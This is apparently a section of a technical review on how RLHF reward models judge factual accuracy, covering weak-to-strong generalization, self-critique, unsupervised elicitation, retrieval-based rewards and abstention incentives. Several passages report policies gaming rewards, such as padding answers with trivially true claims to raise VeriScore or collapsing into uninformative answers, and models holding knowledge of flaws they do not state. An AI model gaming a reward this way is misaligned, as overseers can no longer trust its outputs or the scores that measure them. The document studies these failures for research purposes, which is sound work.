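This classifier has much the same form as a reward head, so the result suggests that a reward model's weights can support accurate scores on facts that the model would rarely state. But the classifier learned from answers marked correct or incorrect, whereas a reward head learns from people's preferences. Whether the reward head's scores are accurate therefore depends on how consistently the preferences in its training data favor correct answers.

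Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found a related gap between judging an answer and explaining what is wrong with it. Their models summarized particular aspects of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft.

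The same model learned to write summaries, to say whether a summary had a flaw, and to describe the flaw. Saunders and colleagues trained the tasks together so that anything the model knew when writing a summary would also be available when criticising it. To measure its judgement of a summary, they used the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies:

Pr(Yes) / ( Pr(Yes) + Pr(No) )

where "Yes" means that the summary has a flaw. They then compared this judgement with the quality of the written critiques. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers found no clear trend of critiques catching up with judgements. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into words.

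This is mildly encouraging for reward models, because a numerical score is closer to a judgement than to a written critique, so it can reflect a flaw that the model would fail to describe. It is less encouraging for the labelers who supply the training data, since they can only act on flaws they find themselves or read about. Model-written critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries, and find deliberately planted flaws 50% more often. But if the model detects a flaw and doesn't describe it, that flaw may never be reflected in the labels.

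### Learning from a weaker labeler

Burns and colleagues tested the second requirement, that a model should learn more from imperfect labels than the labels contain. They used a small language model in place of the fallible human, in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, which produced labels with mistakes in them.
2. They fine-tuned a large model on the small model's labels.
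3. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels.

Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers:

PGR = (large model on weak labels − small model) / (large model on correct labels − small model)

If the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large model is right 80% of the time when trained on correct labels and 70% when trained on the small model's labels, the PGR is 0.5. A large model that only learned to imitate the small one would have a PGR of 0.

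The team used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. On 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions, even where they contradicted those labels, raised this to nearly 80%. These results support the hopeful reply, since GPT-4 learned the tasks while avoiding many of its supervisor's mistakes.

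Reward modelling gave the worst results of the three kinds of task, which also included chess puzzles. On data that OpenAI had collected to train reward models for ChatGPT, the large models usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. The biggest improvement came from first fine-tuning the large model on relevant text without labels, but most of the gap remained. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to models that people can't reliably judge.

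The experiment shows that a better-informed model doesn't automatically overcome poor preference labels. It doesn't show directly that the reward models failed to use their knowledge of what is true, because the "correct" labels in this task were human preferences. A large model that recovered the whole gap would predict people's choices as well as it could, which in the worked example means becoming the approval tracker. The experiment therefore can't show how a better-informed model would score a falsehood that people like.

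Burns and colleagues acknowledge that imitation of the supervisor's errors may be easier to avoid in their experiment than in future. GPT-4 had little reason to learn how a much smaller model makes mistakes, but it has read a great deal about how people make them, so human errors might be easier for a reward model to copy. Pretraining text also contains many examples of people doing these tasks well, which could make the right behaviour unusually easy to bring out.

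*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) offers a mathematical account of when a strong model improves on its labels. For regression, in which a model predicts a number and squared differences measure its error, the paper proves that

error of the strong model ≤ error of the weak labels − misfit

The misfit is the average squared difference between the strong model's predictions and the weak labels. In the simplest version of the theorem, the strong model can learn the correct function. If the strong model reproduces the weak labels exactly, the misfit is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

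The church example fits this formula exactly. If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, then with 30 wrong labels out of 1,000, the labels have an error of 0.03. Training with squared error gives the same scores as before.

| Reward model | Misfit with the labels | Error compared with the truth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth tracker | 0.0282 | 0.0018 | 0.03 |
| Approval tracker | 0.0210 | 0.0090 | 0.03 |

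Both reward models are more accurate than the labels, because each averages over labels that differ from claim to claim. But the approval tracker's error is five times the truth tracker's because it fits the labels better. The usual test of a reward model is how accurately it predicts labelers' choices, and that test would wrongly rank the approval tracker higher.

The theorem also shows that the hopeful reply depends on a limitation of the truth tracker, which does well because it can't represent the labelers' bias toward references. A real reward model can represent both the date and the reference, so the formula alone doesn't determine which it will use.

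### Reward models without human labels

If human labels teach a reward model to copy human mistakes, a developer could try to train it without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, which fine-tunes a pretrained model on labels that the model generates itself. The method searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other. Correct labels should be more coherent in this sense than a set in which some are wrong.

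The method matched training on correct labels, and did better than training on crowdsourced human labels, on three tasks. The first two were judging solutions to school mathematics problems and choosing the more helpful of two replies. The third used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant here because a model that labelled claims by what people tend to believe should have done badly on that task.

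The researchers then used the method to train a reward model, which they used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. The overall result is good evidence that a pretrained model contains much of what a reward model needs. The weaker results in mathematics and coding are concerning because correctness matters most there, but we can't tell from the averages whether the reward model lacked the knowledge or didn't use it.

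People's beliefs about a subject can also be consistent with each other and still be wrong, an objection that Christiano and colleagues raised to consistency checks on a reporter. A method that looks for coherent labels could find "what most people would say" instead of what is true, if that distinction were more prominent in the model. The TruthfulQA result suggests that this did not happen with those questions, but they concern well-known misconceptions that many writers have corrected. Probably nobody has corrected a false date for an obscure church.

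*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applies the method to moral judgements. The researchers generated labels for 4,000 examples and used them to train a first reward model, based on a Mistral language model. They then used that model to label the remaining data and trained a final reward model on the result. The final model's accuracy was 71.3–75.4%, close to that of a reward model trained with human labels. The researchers also trained a policy against each of these two reward models.

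Moral judgements are a poor test of whether a reward model scores by truth or by human approval, because the standard of accuracy is also a human judgement. A more direct test would use factual claims on which labelers are known to make a particular mistake, as with the parish register. Researchers could train two reward models from the same checkpoint, one on the labelers' judgements and the other on labels chosen for coherence, and compare how they score the false claims that people tend to approve.

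## How else can a reward model be given the knowledge it lacks?

A developer can put evidence in the reward model's input, so that the reward model can check facts it hasn't stored. This can greatly reduce the policy's false statements without much damage to its other skills, but it helps only where someone has written the relevant fact down. Developers can also reward the policy for stating facts it has stored and for abstaining when it has none, so that it makes fewer claims that the reward model might misjudge.

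### Looking claims up while scoring

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained two policies, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 4B, with what they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the team chose prompts that call for checkable facts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. It searched Google with the reply recorded in the collection, saved up to ten web pages per prompt, and dropped prompts with fewer than three.
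2. During training, the policy writes eight answers to each prompt.
3. For each answer, a search program picks the eight passages from the saved pages that best match the prompt and the answer.
4. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, reads the prompt, the answer and the passages, and looks for contradictions.
5. The answer earns a reward of 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

One wrong date in a long biography therefore costs the policy the whole reward. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1.

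The team compared this reward with two others. One, VeriScore, splits an answer into claims and returns the share that the passages support. The other is a language model's rating of the answer's overall quality, from 0 to 10.

| Qwen3 8B | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Average on ten tests of other skills | Helpfulness (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 61.6 | 54.7 |
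| Quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 60.6 | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 59.6 | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 62.2 | 53.9 |

The policy trained with the binary reward mostly dropped wrong claims. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6 on average, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). On PopQA, a set of short questions about people and things of varying fame, wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% and correct ones from about 20% to 18%. When prompted to guess, the policy was as accurate as before training, so it had not lost the facts.

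The quality rating made long answers less accurate because the judge rewarded detail more than accuracy. When the team corrected a factual error in a sample answer, the judge raised the answer's score by only 0.1.

VeriScore reduced false claims almost as much in long answers, but a policy can raise a graded score without correcting any false claims. Suppose six of an answer's ten claims are true, so it scores 0.6. Adding ten obviously true claims raises the score to 0.8, while the binary reward stays at 0. Chen and colleagues found that the policy trained with VeriScore drifted towards general statements, which explains its lower score for helpfulness. They also tried converting VeriScore to 1 or 0 at a threshold of 0.5, and having the verifier give a rating from 0 to 10. Both versions reduced helpfulness more than the binary reward did.

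The way the runs were stopped makes the comparison less clear-cut. The team stopped a run if any test of other skills fell by more than 10%, which partly explains why those skills were preserved. The team also stopped the VeriScore runs after 1,000 steps, about half the usual length. The gap was much narrower for the smaller policy than for the larger one. The smaller policy averaged 58.2 on other skills with the binary reward and 57.5 with VeriScore.

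The binary reward also gives the policy no reason to answer a question it might get wrong. If its answer is right with probability c, answering earns c on average and abstaining earns 1. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages the policy from abstaining. In one test with the penalty's weight β set to 0.001, the policy learned to write short, uninformative answers. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this.

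### Captions for a reward model that misreads pictures

An earlier experiment began with almost the arrangement that the Llama 2 team recommended. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained LLaVA-RLHF, a model that answers questions about images. They started the reward model from a supervised fine-tuned model of the same kind as the policy. The reward model inherited that model's limited ability to interpret images and sometimes failed to detect invented details.

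The team then gave the reward model text that the policy did not receive. For most pictures this was five existing captions, and for some questions it was written explanations of the answer. The team trained the reward model on the same 10,000 human comparisons as before, adding the extra text to its input during both training and scoring. On questions with a known answer, such as yes-or-no questions, the policy also lost reward for choosing the wrong option.

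| Training of the 7-billion-weight policy | Size of the reward model | Score on hallucination test (higher is better) | General quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | None | 1.8 | 86.3 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 7 billion | 1.8 | 87.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 13 billion | 1.8 | 93.4 |
| RLHF with extra facts | 13 billion | 2.1 | 94.1 |

Under ordinary RLHF, a larger reward model led to better-rated answers but did not improve the hallucination score, which rose only in the version with extra facts.

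The captions may not account for all of the improvement, because that version also penalized length. Ordinary RLHF had taught the policy to write longer answers, which tend to contain more hallucinations. The hallucination test has only 96 questions, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well on it. A run with the captions but without the other penalties would have shown how much the captions contributed.

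### Reference answers and checked reasoning

A scorer can also be given the correct answer as input, but Atmakuru and Goyal found that this doesn't stop a policy from memorising false statements in its reasoning. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to incorrect reasoning steps. They then designed a reward that covers both the answer and the steps leading to it.

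Their method compares the final answer with a reference answer and each sentence of the reasoning with supplied evidence, such as passages from Wikipedia. The total reward is

R(y) = R_answer(y) + (1/N) · Σ R_fact(z_j)

where R_answer is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of sentences. For each sentence z_j, R_fact is 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if the evidence does neither.

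Suppose a correct answer follows four sentences, and the evidence supports two, contradicts one and doesn't settle the fourth. The reward is 1 + (2 − 1)/4 = 1.25. A correct answer after four false sentences gets 0, less than the 1 a wrong answer gets after four true ones.

Training normally makes every part of an above-average answer more likely, but this method makes a sentence in such an answer less likely if it contradicts the evidence. Li and Ng report fewer hallucinations and better mathematical reasoning with Qwen2.5 and Llama models. The method needs evidence for every step as well as a reference answer.

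### Where the evidence runs out

If no document gives the village church's date, searching can't show whether 1340 or 1430 is right, and none of these rules can tell the two apart. Chen and colleagues' verifier checks only for contradictions, so both dates would score 1. VeriScore counts only supported claims, so either date would lower the score, and a policy that could give the right date would learn to leave it out. Li and Ng's factual score is 0 for either date.

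Retrieval can also miss a document that does exist. Before training, Chen and colleagues searched the web using a reply that the policy hadn't written, and saved the pages they found. If the policy later adds a false detail about something that reply didn't cover, the saved pages may not cover it either, and the error goes unpunished.

The other constraint is computation. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed a reward based on FActScore, which checks an answer one fact at a time. Generating the policy's answers took about 35 seconds per training step, while scoring them took 1,056 seconds. Each answer needed about 52 searches. Chen and colleagues processed answers two to four times as fast as with VeriScore by using a verifier that reads the whole answer at once, but they still needed four copies of a 32-billion-weight model.

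### Rewarding the policy for what it already knows

Li and colleagues, a team at the Chinese company Baidu, avoided most of this cost by looking everything up before reinforcement learning began. Their method compares the facts that a policy states with the facts that its pretrained model can produce:

1. The pretrained model writes eight answers to each question.
2. One model splits the answers into claims, and another checks each claim against a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025.
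3. The supported claims, without duplicates and minor details, become a checklist for that question. For Qwen2.5 14B, a checklist has 11 facts on average.
4. The supported and refuted claims also serve as training data for a truthfulness reward model. It starts from the same pretrained model as the policy and rates claims without any documents.

During reinforcement learning, another model compares the policy's answer with the checklist. Let a be the number of listed facts that the answer states correctly, b the number it contradicts and m the number it leaves out. Then

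recall = a / (a + b + m)

precision = a / (a + b)

The factual part of the reward is

¼ · recall + ¼ · precision + ½ · truth

where truth is the truthfulness reward model's average score for all the claims in the answer. Smaller terms cover general quality, length and format. If an answer gets six of 11 listed facts right, contradicts two and omits three, its recall is 0.55 and its precision 0.75. With an average truth score of 0.8, the factual reward is 0.72.

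This design builds shared knowledge into the reward. The policy starts from a pretrained model, and the checklist contains only facts that this model produced, so the policy raises its recall score by stating what it learned in pretraining. The truthfulness reward model starts from the same pretrained model, and it learns from claims that reflect the same gaps in knowledge, as Kang and colleagues' conservative reward model did.

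The mix of labels matters here, as it did in the worked example. About 95% of the claims that Wikipedia either supported or refuted were true, so a reward model trained on them directly would tend to score any claim it couldn't judge at about 0.95. The team repeated the refuted claims and removed supported ones until there were two true claims for every false one. That should lower the score for a claim the model can't judge to about 0.67, so adding one to an otherwise reliable answer would lower the answer's average score.

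Li and colleagues varied the weights to see what each part of the reward contributed. In the table, LongWiki is a test of long answers on Wikipedia topics. Its recall is the number of supported facts in an answer divided by 32, capped at 1.

| Factual reward for Qwen2.5 14B | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 |
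| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 |

The truthfulness reward alone produced the most accurate answers, but they contained far fewer facts. Adding the checklist restored the facts but made the answers somewhat less accurate. The team seems to have picked the weights for the combined reward by comparing results on these same tests, which probably inflates its scores a little.

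Part of the gain comes from facts that the policy had stored but didn't state. Before training, Qwen2.5 14B Instruct wrote that the lawyer Amal Clooney had studied at St Edmund Hall, Oxford, and Columbia Law School. After training, it correctly named St Hugh's College and New York University.

In one comparison, a lookup-based reward using FActScore was slightly better at removing errors than Li and colleagues' method. The policy, which had first learned from answers by DeepSeek-R1, reached a FActScore of 57.6% with the lookup-based reward and 55.7% with Li and colleagues' method, but its LongWiki recall was 0.472 with the lookup-based reward and 0.663 with their method. After about 20 hours of reusable preparation, their method took 127 seconds per step for scoring, compared with 1,056 for the lookup-based reward.

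The method does not teach the policy new facts, which Li and colleagues say was deliberate. It also cannot check facts that are not written down. For the 14-billion-weight model, Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted about 17% of the extracted claims, and the team left them out of the truthfulness reward model's training.

### Making "I don't know" worth more than a wrong answer

Short questions allow a simpler incentive. *TruthRL* describes training with the payoffs of the earlier worked example (1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one). The policy learns by a method called group relative policy optimisation, which draws several answers to the same question and gives each an advantage:

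A_i = (r_i − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. Suppose two of four answers abstain and two are wrong. The rewards are 0, 0, −1 and −1, so the abstentions have an advantage of 1 and the wrong answers have an advantage of −1. If abstaining also earned −1, all four rewards would be equal and the policy would learn nothing from them. With the three-level reward, abstaining becomes more likely when wrong answers outnumber correct ones in the group, and less likely when correct answers outnumber wrong ones.

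The researchers trained policies on one set of questions and tested them on four. The table gives the averages.

| Policy and reward | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 3.1 8B, no documents* | | | |
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| −1 for abstaining | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| 0 for abstaining | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| *Qwen2.5 7B, no documents* | | | |
| Before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
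| −1 for abstaining | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| 0 for abstaining | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| *Llama 3.1 8B, with retrieved documents* | | | |
| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| −1 for abstaining | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| 0 for abstaining | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Without documents, Llama left almost half the questions unanswered. Compared with the policy that always answered, it gave 5.7 fewer correct answers and 42.8 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Qwen gave 10 fewer correct answers and 57.7 fewer wrong ones. Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on the use, since a medical reference service might accept it but someone playing a pub quiz would rather have the guesses.

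A developer can adjust this trade-off by changing the reward for abstaining. If that reward is v, a policy that is right with probability c should answer when 2c − 1 > v. The threshold, 50% in the worked example, falls to 25% for v = −0.5 and rises to 75% for v = 0.5. On the question set used for training, with documents available, raising v from 0 to 0.5 lowered the share of wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8%. It lowered the share of correct answers by more, from 56.6% to 50.5%.

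The researchers also tried adjusting the reward for questions beyond the policy's knowledge. Before reinforcement learning, they sampled 256 answers from the policy for each training question. If none was correct, abstaining on that question received a reward of 1 instead of 0. On average, this did slightly worse than the simple version. They attribute the result to the record of what the policy knew, which was fixed before training and became outdated as the policy changed.

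Rewarding abstention more than errors does not give the scorer any knowledge. The experiment worked because the scorer could distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, which the uninformed reward model in the church example cannot do.

### What supplied evidence implies about shared lineage

If a reward model from the policy's lineage scores responses more accurately with evidence in its input, that lineage had not given it all the knowledge it needed. Sun and colleagues' reward model is an example, although the other penalties complicate their result. The judges in *No Free Labels* also graded much more accurately when given an expert's answer.

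Li and colleagues' truthfulness reward model gives a rough measure of how much knowledge is still missing. The 14-billion-weight version started from the policy's own pretrained model and learned from that model's own claims, about as close a match as a developer could arrange. On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, it was right 83.5% of the time. The pretrained model scored 81.0% with only a few examples in its prompt, so most of the ability was there before reward training. The correct labels were based on Wikipedia, so a scorer reading the same articles could in principle have avoided the reward model's remaining errors, about one claim in six.

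Evidence may also make it matter less which model family the scorer comes from. When models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families graded *TruthRL*'s Llama policy on the same question set, they put its share of wrong answers at 19.4%, 20.2% and 18.2%. They were grading the finished policy, so this doesn't show that training against each of them would have given the same result. Chen and colleagues only tried a verifier from the policy's own family, four to eight times the policy's size.
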